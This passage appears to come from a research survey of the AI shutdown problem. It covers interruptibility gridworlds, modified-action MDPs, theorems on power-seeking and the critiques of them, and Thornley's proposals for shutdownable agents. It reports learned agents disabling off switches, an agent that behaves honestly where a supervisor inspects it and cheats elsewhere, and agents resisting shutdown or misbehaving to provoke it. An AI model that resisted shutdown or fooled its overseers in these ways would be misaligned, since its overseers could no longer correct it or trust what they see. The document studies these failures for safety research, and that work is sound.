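*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned safe interruptibility into a standard test, as part of a set of small, chessboard-like worlds that each illustrate a safety problem. All eight authors, including Orseau and Tom Everitt, were at DeepMind, so this safety-motivated extension came from researchers close to the original work.

In the off-switch world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, up to a limit of 100 steps. Its path leads through a corridor with an interruption tile. Half the time, the tile holds the agent in place until the episode ends, which leaves it with a score of about −100. The agent can prevent this by detouring to a button that disables the tile. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts only the episodes without an interruption, so the extra steps of the detour lower it.

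Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents that were new at the time, A2C, which learned on-policy, and Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning that learned off-policy. After a million steps, A2C had learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it. Despite this, their plotted average scores differed by only 4 points. The averages leave out the worst quarter of the 20 runs.

These results suggested that the 2016 distinction between algorithms could carry over from tables to neural networks. They also bear on whether policy search can be made safely interruptible, which Orseau and Armstrong had left open, since A2C is a form of policy search and failed in its ordinary form.

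Rainbow passed only after a small change to its code. When the interruption replaced its chosen move, "left", with "up", it had to learn from "up". Otherwise, it would have treated getting stuck as a result of its own choice. This may also explain why the Q-learning robot in Riedl and Harrison's grid disabled the button, despite the 2016 theorem. The robot seems to have treated being moved away as a result of whatever action it had chosen.

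*Parenting* (2019) used the same world to test an agent that learns from a person's preferences between short clips of its behaviour. After asking the person 50 questions, the agent did not press the button in any of 100 trials. It left the button alone because the person would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoids interruption, which is a different reason from Rainbow's.

### Which learning objectives ignore an override

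Leike and colleagues had suggested that an agent ignores interruptions if it learns off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is not the deciding factor. They introduced the modified-action Markov decision process, which adds one function to the standard model:

P_A(a | π, s)

This function gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without interference, it is simply π(a | s). Interruptions, faulty motors and rules that forbid certain actions all change it. The function can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a program before letting it act. The model is therefore more general than the 2016 interruption scheme.

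Whether an agent responds to P_A depends on the objective its algorithm pursues. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, ·)]

P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with or without overrides. The agent behaves as if every action it chooses will happen. The same is true of "Virtual Sarsa", which replaces the maximum with the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides, so off-policy learning cannot be the explanation.

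"Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that actually happens next. It accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the action it is choosing now. Such an agent may avoid places where people will interfere with it, but it will not adjust its present action to get past a supervisor. Its equations sometimes have no solution.

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep the ones that score highest. They treat an override like anything else that affects the score, so they may favour a policy that avoids supervisors or deceives them.

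Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a world where an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Doing the task as intended earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which subtracts 3 points. The table also shows results for two of the DeepMind gridworlds, the off-switch world and one where drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes later moves erratic.

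| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Points | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 | Yes | No |

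The agent earns points for its preferred choice, but 10% of the time the environment sends it to the other place. In the simulation task, each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy learned to behave well where the supervisor was looking and to cheat where it mattered. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here, although they earn less, because their attempts to cheat reveal the flaw in the reward.

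As the whisky example shows, an agent that ignores changes to its actions, including overrides, will not protect itself from damage that causes such changes. Designers can sometimes get an agent to both ignore overrides and avoid damage by treating the effects of whisky as part of the environment and the off switch as a change to the agent's actions, but they have to decide this in advance.

The results also limit Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. Langlois and Everitt cite it for the assumption that reinforcement learning always produces agents that maximise reward, but in their simulation task only the evolution strategy did so. However, the simulated worlds were small, and the convergence proofs cover only tabular algorithms.

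The paper appeared at AAAI 2021. Eric Langlois was affiliated with DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Everitt was affiliated only with DeepMind. The work counts as safety-motivated, though part of its support came from Canada's science research council, an ordinary public research funder. The acknowledgements thank Orseau and Carey.

### Extensions from outside the safety groups

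A full-text search of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 found one clear extension of safe interruptibility by a group with no visible tie to AI safety. The search used the queries "safely interruptible agents", "modified-action MDP" and "dynamic safe interruptibility". It did not follow citations, so it could have missed work that uses other terms or never appeared as a preprint.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extended safe interruptibility to drones in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They asked what happens after a pilot or a collision-avoidance system takes over from a drone's navigation program and then hands control back. The program cannot see all the surrounding traffic, so it relies on a memory of earlier observations. During an override, this memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the program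 did not make.

Conrad and colleagues combined Langlois and Everitt's model with partial observation. They also added a rule to Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme that gives the probability of handing back control after a certain number of steps. In their simulations, overrides caused a standard program to fail 23% of the missions it would otherwise have completed. Clearing its memory at the handover made collisions more likely, because the program also lost useful information. Programs that received a signal when somebody had overridden them failed 7% to 14% of those missions. Collisions after the handover fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%. The new designs also did better in a smaller test with one human operator.

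The training method partly resembles the pruning done at EPFL. The part of the program that chooses actions gets no direct credit or blame for steps when somebody overrode it. However, the part that estimates future reward still learns from those steps, so the method does not guarantee that a program won't learn to avoid overrides. The overrides in training came at random times, so the program had little opportunity to avoid them.

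All four authors work at Cranfield University in England, and the European Union funded the project through its air-traffic research programme. They are concerned with flight safety, not risk from advanced AI, so the paper is the best counterexample so far to the claim that only groups motivated by AI safety extended this work. However, it appeared ten years after the original and was written by aviation engineers who use reinforcement learning.

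The other search results were weaker. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong, as well as Langlois and Everitt, in discussing language agents that work in groups, where an interruption can clear up a misunderstanding. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites the 2016 paper in recommending that overseers be able to stop whole networks of agents, including any tasks the agents have delegated.

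Some papers share only the vocabulary of safe interruptibility. In *Learning to Interrupt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2018) train a robot to decide when to break off one of its own routines. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether web-browsing agents can cope when a user revises a request halfway through. Counting papers by the word "interruptible" alone would therefore overstate the 2016 paper's influence.

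## 2019–2022: Theorems on power-seeking at NeurIPS

The theorems on power-seeking concern how many of an agent's possible goals would give it a reason to resist shutdown, a different question from what an agent learns when people override it, which is the subject of research on safe interruptibility. Omohundro had argued informally that almost any goal would give an agent a reason to resist. Several researchers later tried to prove something similar, and two of their papers appeared in the main track of NeurIPS. Critics mostly accept the proofs but dispute how much they imply about real machines.

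### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action for every region, and some actions are possible only if it spends resources there. Actions can also produce resources, which the agent may then use in any region. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total utility.

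The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in some region, but resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without extra resources. Every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region.

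The same is true even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is large enough. For example, suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 20 elsewhere without extra resources and 27 with them, and the best and worst states of the region differ by 5. Since 27 is more than 20 + 5, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. If the agent could achieve only 24 with the extra resources, the theorem would not determine whether every optimal strategy does so.

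In the paper's "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits, which can be 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others. If the region where people live has no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all of that region's bits except perhaps one. If the region has some weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there, because it can always burn one 0 for the energy to change another into a 1. The agent never leaves people alone, contrary to what some sceptics had predicted of a powerful AI. In the general model, the agent trades with people only if trade brings in more than taking their resources by force.

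Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems "are not mathematically difficult" and that no real system could work out the best strategy. Their model is poorly suited to the shutdown problem because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. To represent the agent's death, they would have to add a rule that its actions have no effect once certain regions reach certain states.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student at Berkeley and an associate of MIRI, which supported the work. MIRI announced the paper as a poster for a workshop at AAAI-16. "Corrigibility" was also an AAAI workshop paper, a year earlier.

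### Power as average attainable value

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) used an ordinary finite-state Markov decision process, with no built-in notion of resources, to study what the best policies for different reward functions have in common.

They define power as the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure an agent's power in state s, they take the most it could earn from there under one reward function R, then average over many reward functions:

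POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of s under the best policy for R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can either let its owner switch it off or roll into the hall, and from there settle permanently in the kitchen, the bedroom or the study. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. Once off, the robot stays off, so its power there is the average reward of a single state, 1/2. In the hall, it can choose the best of three rooms, so its power is the average of the highest of three such numbers, 3/4. With n rooms, it would be n/(n + 1).

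A very patient robot cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so rolling into the hall is optimal with probability 3/4 and accepting shutdown with probability 1/4. This holds for any continuous distribution, as long as the rewards are independent draws from it. A less patient robot also cares about the reward for the hall itself. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that the hall is optimal is

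(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

This rises from 1/2 for a robot that cares only about the next step to 3/4 for a very patient one.

The same kind of counting works for games if one ignores their usual scores and considers arbitrary rewards for the final position. Turner gives examples in the forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In one game of noughts and crosses, a move that keeps five endings open is best for 50% of reward functions, while each move that ends the game is best for only 10%. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of other endings.

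### What "most reward functions" means

The rewards for real tasks are not independent random numbers, so the published theorems instead count rearrangements of a given set of rewards. Suppose designers give the robot 10 points for being off, 6 for the kitchen, 3 for the bedroom and 1 for the study. These four numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Being off gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that for any starting set of numbers, at least half of such rearrangements favour it, ignoring ties.

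The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. The hall leads to a state, "kitchen", that is like "off" in that the robot can never leave once it enters. Swapping the rewards for "off" and "kitchen" turns any reward function that makes shutdown best into one that makes the hall best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the hall as favour shutdown.

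One of the paper's main results holds for every discount factor, but only if every path the agent could follow after one action has a step-for-step counterpart after the other. The robot would meet this condition if it could stay in the hall. Another result covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward, and requires only that one action lead to more end states than the other. From this, Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

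Optimal policies do not always lead to the state with the most power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a world where one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three endings, and a second action leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the first state has power 3/4 and the second has power 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because it can be a more direct way to reach the endings the two states share.

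The definition also credits an agent with knowledge it may not have. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery, so by this measure anyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. Another appendix addresses this by replacing the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about.

### From a draft to a spotlight

The claims became more modest as the mathematics became more general. In an earlier version without co-authors, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) covered only deterministic environments and assumed that rewards were drawn independently from a single distribution. Turner still concluded that optimal farsighted agents "will usually acquire resources", and that the best farsighted policies of most reinforcement-learning agents in the real world "are malign".

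The forum post originally claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of the results, and Turner corrected the post. Over the following year, Turner spent several hundred hours extending the theorems and rewriting the paper. Later versions allowed for chance, and by July 2021 the theorems no longer needed independent rewards. In the published paper, the claim about resources is only a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues warn that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

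About a year after the first draft, Turner mentioned three reviews from NeurIPS in a comment. Two were extremely positive, and one was very negative and "pointed out real shortcomings", which Turner had since corrected. Turner also planned to wait for peer review before circulating the argument to sceptics such as Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021 as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers, and listed it under "Theory" and "Reinforcement Learning and Planning", where researchers with no special interest in safety could have come across it.

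Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli were at Oregon State University, Logan Smith at Mississippi State University, and Shah and Andrew Critch at Berkeley. CHAI supported Turner, Shah and Critch. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both support work on risks to humanity's future, also funded Turner. The paper therefore counts as safety-motivated.

The US National Science Foundation funded Tadepalli, who had worked on reinforcement learning since the 1990s. That work included agents that maximise average reward, the setting of the result about shutdown. Turner, who was Tadepalli's doctoral student, seems to have brought the problem to Tadepalli, since the 2019 draft thanks Tadepalli for feedback but does not list Tadepalli as an author. Hadfield-Menell may similarly have brought the off-switch game to Abbeel.

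Tadepalli is nonetheless a stronger counterexample to the claim of neglect than Abbeel, who had closer ties to CHAI. Tadepalli also later wrote a second paper on the subject with Turner and no one from CHAI.

### Agents that are not optimal

Trained programs rarely find the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. They treat an agent as a procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and brings about outcomes with certain probabilities. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the outcome is in A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement φ of the settings has the following property for every θ:

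if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

The rearrangement φ turns every setting that makes the agent favour A into one that makes it favour B. Suppose n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice. Turner and Tadepalli proved that, among all the rearranged versions of any setting, at least n times as many then make the agent favour B as make it favour A.

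For example, suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry, or with an apple, and that the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two give death the highest utility and four give it to one of the fruits, so n is 2. For the robot vacuum cleaner, n is 3, from the 18 and six rearrangements counted above.

The theorem also covers agents that don't maximise anything, such as one that picks an ending at random, or one with a dial numbered from 1 to 6 that chooses death at 1 and fruit at every other number. It does not cover an agent that chooses death at every setting.

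Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward can't send it elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, and the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and one of the others contains a sword. If the key is worth more, the agent stays in the first room, but if the designers swap the two values, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be easier to retarget in this way, and will therefore tend to seek power under most reward functions.

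The result depends on what the settings control. Suppose that only one of five opening moves, climbing down a ladder, keeps the player alive. If the settings assign rewards to the moves themselves, most make the agent choose one of the other four and die. If they assign rewards to final outcomes, most make it climb down, because survival leads to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents rewarded for moves less worrying but also less useful.

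They acknowledge that their analysis of the game is only partly formal and that they do not know how to apply the theorem to infinite worlds that an agent can only partly observe. They also write that the results are no cause for concern if an AI shares human interests, since people might want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation. That is reasonable if the threat is an accident, but a corrigible robot would not resist its makers' attempts to switch it off.

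The paper appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2022. It gives Oregon State as the only affiliation and names no funder.

### How much follows

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to the forum post about the first set of theorems, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. Reward is a signal that adjusts a neural network during training, and the trained network may not be trying to maximise it. A robot that earned reward for clean rooms may have learned only habits that led to clean rooms during training. If so, counting reward functions is little help in predicting what it will do elsewhere. Turner did not withdraw the theorems, and wrote that the 2022 paper treats reward more realistically.

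Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind addressed trained agents directly in a 2023 preprint, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Many goals usually fit those rewards, and they can differ in situations that never came up in training. Krakovna and Kramár proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. This answers part of Turner's objection, but only for networks that end up pursuing a definite goal.

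John Wentworth criticised the choice of model in a review of Turner's post. A Markov decision process treats the whole world as a single state, so it is hard to say which parts of the world an agent controls, what counts as a resource, or whether two agents are competing for it. Turner agreed, and compared the theorems to results in algebra that reveal much about an object's structure, but only once its size is known. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has separate regions and resources only because they assumed them from the start.

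Another reader pointed out that one could present the same theorems as good news, because they suggest that optimal agents tend to avoid irreversible changes. Turner replied that agents keep their options open only until they use them up to get what they want.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines what the theorems contribute to the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, wrote it, and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published it as a working paper. Thorstad argues that a goal can be useful to an agent without the agent doing whatever it takes to achieve it. Money would help him achieve many things, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if there were no risk of being caught. Showing that AI threatens humanity would require showing that agents will seek power to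 a catastrophic degree, which the theorems are not designed to measure.

This objection matters less for the shutdown problem, where avoiding shutdown is itself the behaviour in question, but Thorstad's other objections still apply. One is that the theorems leave out what designers want. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most random rearrangements of the moral values of these four actions favour harming her, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to do so. Similarly, if the designers of the robot vacuum cleaner actually give it 10 points for being off, it makes no difference that 18 of the 24 rearrangements would have sent it into the hall.

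Turner had anticipated this objection. According to the 2019 draft, if most goals lead to power-seeking, designers need a specific reason to believe that their goal does not, even if they don't choose it at random. The forum post compares this to a computer that usually blows up when someone types random strings. Its owner would find out why before starting to type a thesis on it. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show how likely designers are to get the reward wrong.

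Thorstad also questions the assumption that shutdown is a single state. Designers could replace it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. For the robot vacuum cleaner, nine standby modes would be enough, since nine of the twelve end states would then be harmless and a patient robot would choose one of them with probability 3/4.

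One response is that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same. Thorstad argues that the number of states would then be a poor guide to behaviour, which would also undermine the original argument about shutdown. If the agent does regard them as different, designers can remove the threat by building a Dreamland. The comparison is not quite fair, because an agent in Dreamland can still make choices, unlike one that is switched off. But it does show that the theorems depend on how the modeller divides the world into states.

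Thorstad makes a similar point about the Bit Universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect that designers would assign little weight to the region where people live. If they assigned it a large weight, the agent would bring in resources from elsewhere instead of plundering the region, but it would still fill the region with 1s whether or not the people there wanted them.

Thorstad draws on work by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who asked what follows if one assumes very little about an agent's designers. By Thorstad's account, Gallow found only tendencies to keep options open, preserve present goals and leave less to chance. Gallow also doubts that taking power from people would keep options open, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

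Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, is somewhat more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting behaviour, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney argues that the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete power.

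## 2024–2026: The shutdown problem in philosophy journals

While Thorstad and other philosophers were questioning the power-seeking theorems, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, was proving new theorems about shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) starts from the agent's preferences rather than counting reward functions, and asks which patterns of preference would lead the agent to interfere with its shutdown button.

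Thornley calls this work "constructive decision theory", the study of how people want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way. Decision theorists usually study how people choose or ought to choose. In this work, the agent should meet the 2015 requirements, except the requirement that any successors it builds can also be stopped.

### Three theorems about preferences

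In Thornley's model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. For example, that chance might be 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one.

The first theorem is that an agent that would rather keep running always tries to prevent a press, and an agent that would rather shut down always tries to cause one. It holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

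- its preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options it has;
- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- it does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button;
- it does not mind a shift of probability between prospects it considers equally good;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
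- it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

The 2015 proofs covered only agents that maximise expected utility. These conditions are weaker, so the theorem covers more agents.

The first theorem does not apply to agents with no preference about the button, but the second shows that such agents are rare if their preferences are also complete. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal, in which case the smallest improvement to either would make the agent prefer it.

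Thornley gives the example of an agent that can have a short or a long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it considers a short life with 3 facts exactly as good as a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that same long life. Each life can therefore tie with at most one life of the other length. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

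By the third theorem, a patient agent will sometimes interfere with the button even when doing so means giving up a lot. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, and that a second step without any facts is worth nothing to it. It then prefers discovering nothing in the first step and 101 facts in the second to discovering 50 facts and shutting down, so it would give up all 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. Other patient agents would make sacrifices to bring shutdown about, and in both cases a more patient agent will sacrifice more.

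An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone must break at least one of the conditions, so Thornley looks for one that designers could safely give up. An agent that could not think one step ahead would have little use. Less patient agents would sacrifice less to interfere with the button, but they would also be worse at long tasks. Designers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but it might learn to avoid only the tricks they had thought of, and still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Armstrong's utility indifference breaks the condition about other options, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues found. The remaining candidate is completeness, which Thornley mentions only as work in progress. Thornley does not identify a condition that is clearly both feasible and useful to drop.

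Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead propose giving an AI agent shutdown as its only final goal in "Shutdown-Seeking AI", which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025. The agent would do useful work because it must do so to be shut down, as when a robot vacuum cleaner cleans the house in order to be switched off. If the agent became dangerously capable, it would probably use its new abilities to switch itself off, which would also warn its makers.

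A robot designed to want to be shut down might misbehave, for example by knocking over a vase, to provoke its owner into pressing the switch. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) are less confident in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They point out that such an agent might behave badly on purpose, or do serious harm to ensure that nobody could ever turn it back on.

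### Preferences only between lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping completeness. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps. Thornley defines preference by behaviour alone. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

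A POST-agent that makes paperclips always chooses a ten-step life with more paperclips over one with fewer. But it chooses at random between any ten-step life and any twenty-step life, even if the longer one contains a million more paperclips. People's preferences can have similar gaps. Somebody might choose at random between pistachio ice cream and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

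In response to the objection that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time, Thornley argues that outside training, no action makes the length of the agent's life certain. The agent's actions only change the probabilities of early and late shutdown. Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as a customer who is happy with any flavour will not bribe an ice-cream seller to rig a prize wheel.

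Thornley proves from these assumptions that the agent is "neutral": it never gives anything up to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. More exactly, suppose two actions allow the same possible lengths of life. If one action is at least as good as the other for every length, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it, however the actions affect the probability of each length.

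In Thornley's numerical example, people want to shut down an agent that cares only about paperclips. If the agent resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to keep running longer.

| Action | If shutdown comes after step 1 | If shutdown comes after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | **1** (90% likely) | **3** (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | **1.8** |

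An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting gives it 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown gives it 1.2. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for a short life and a long one. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if its life is short, and 3 instead of 2 if its life is long, so it allows shutdown even though it has the wrong goal.

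The proof assumes that resisting shutdown uses up some of the agent's resources. Thornley argues that it nearly always does, because time and energy spent resisting can't be used to make paperclips. One exception is an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the shutdown button. Thornley considers this a minor problem, since people can install several buttons and the agent is unlikely to cover them all by chance.

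Neutrality alone does not settle every choice. Suppose an agent can either add $1 to its user's bank account now or invest the money and add $3 in the next step. Adding $1 now is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, under which the agent maximises expected utility as if it could not affect when shutdown comes. If a dollar counts equally whether shutdown comes early or late, adding $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

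The stronger rule can also favour resistance. In another of Thornley's examples, the paperclip agent thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips in the second step. Allowing shutdown then scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. The feeble attempt in the example raises the agent's chance of a longer life from 10% to only 10.01%. This prediction is reassuring if agents reason this way, but it depends on their beliefs and does not follow from neutrality.

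Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it survives to the next step. Stealing makes early shutdown almost certain. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing yields $2 rather than $1 if it is shut down early, and $102 rather than $101 if it survives. People can at least shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

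### Training agents to toss a coin

Thornley and colleagues tested the first step of the proposal on simple agents in small grids. In their main example, the agent collects coins worth 1, 2 or 3 points. Each run ends after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more steps. The agent has time to reach the 3-point coin only if it presses the button, and otherwise the best coin it can reach is worth 2 points.

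The agent plays 64 runs in a row but cannot remember the earlier ones. The reward for a coin falls each time the agent repeats a length of run. It is

0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, N is how often it has already chosen that length in the series, i is the number of the present run, and k is the number of lengths available. If the first four runs were all long, for example, the agent's reward in the fifth is multiplied by 0.81 for another long run and by about 1.23 for a short one. The agent would do best to vary the length, but it can't alternate because it doesn't remember its last choice. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect the most valuable coin it can. Thornley and colleagues proved that this holds for their reward in general.

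They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. "Neutrality" is 1 if the agent chooses both lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
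| New reward | 0.995 | 0.900 |

An agent with a neutrality of 0.199 chooses one length about 97% of the time. The new agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary ones. They also remained fairly neutral in a different grid when the coin for one length was worth up to ten times as much as the other. But "fairly neutral" is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time still scores 0.5.

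Thornley's agents learned by REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method like A2C. In DeepMind's test, the A2C agent had learned to disable the off switch. Thornley's agents also failed by the standard of that test, because about half the time they pressed a button that delays shutdown. The proposal requires agents to choose at random like this in training, and relies on the argument about bribes to show that they will not resist shutdown later. The experiment did not test that argument, but Thornley and colleagues plan to test it in environments where chance affects when shutdown comes.

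*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* in December 2025, according to the published version. The idea in the paper came from a philosopher.

In a follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward with neural networks. On grids not used in training, agents trained with this reward were 11% more useful than ordinary agents with the learning algorithm PPO and 18% more useful with A2C. The group also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reported maximum usefulness and nearly maximum neutrality for its fine-tuned language model. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper on its 2026 website, although the site includes workshop papers as well as the main track.

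Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these scores leave out the reward an agent loses by ending a run early. Usefulness compares an agent only with others that chose the same run length, so ending early doesn't lower its score. In the main grid, an ideal agent with the ordinary reward would earn 3 points a run and an ideal neutral agent would average 2.5, yet both would have a usefulness of 1. If the coin behind the button were worth 100 points, the averages would be 100 and 51, and both agents would still score 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

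Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, overlooking that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection about a driver who refuses to pay a shady character $10 to protect a parked car. The driver is making a mistake because he would rather pay and keep his windscreen than save $10 and lose the windscreen. The neutral agent has no such preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But its users may well want it to keep working, in which case its shutdown is a loss to them.

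### What the theorems say about catastrophe

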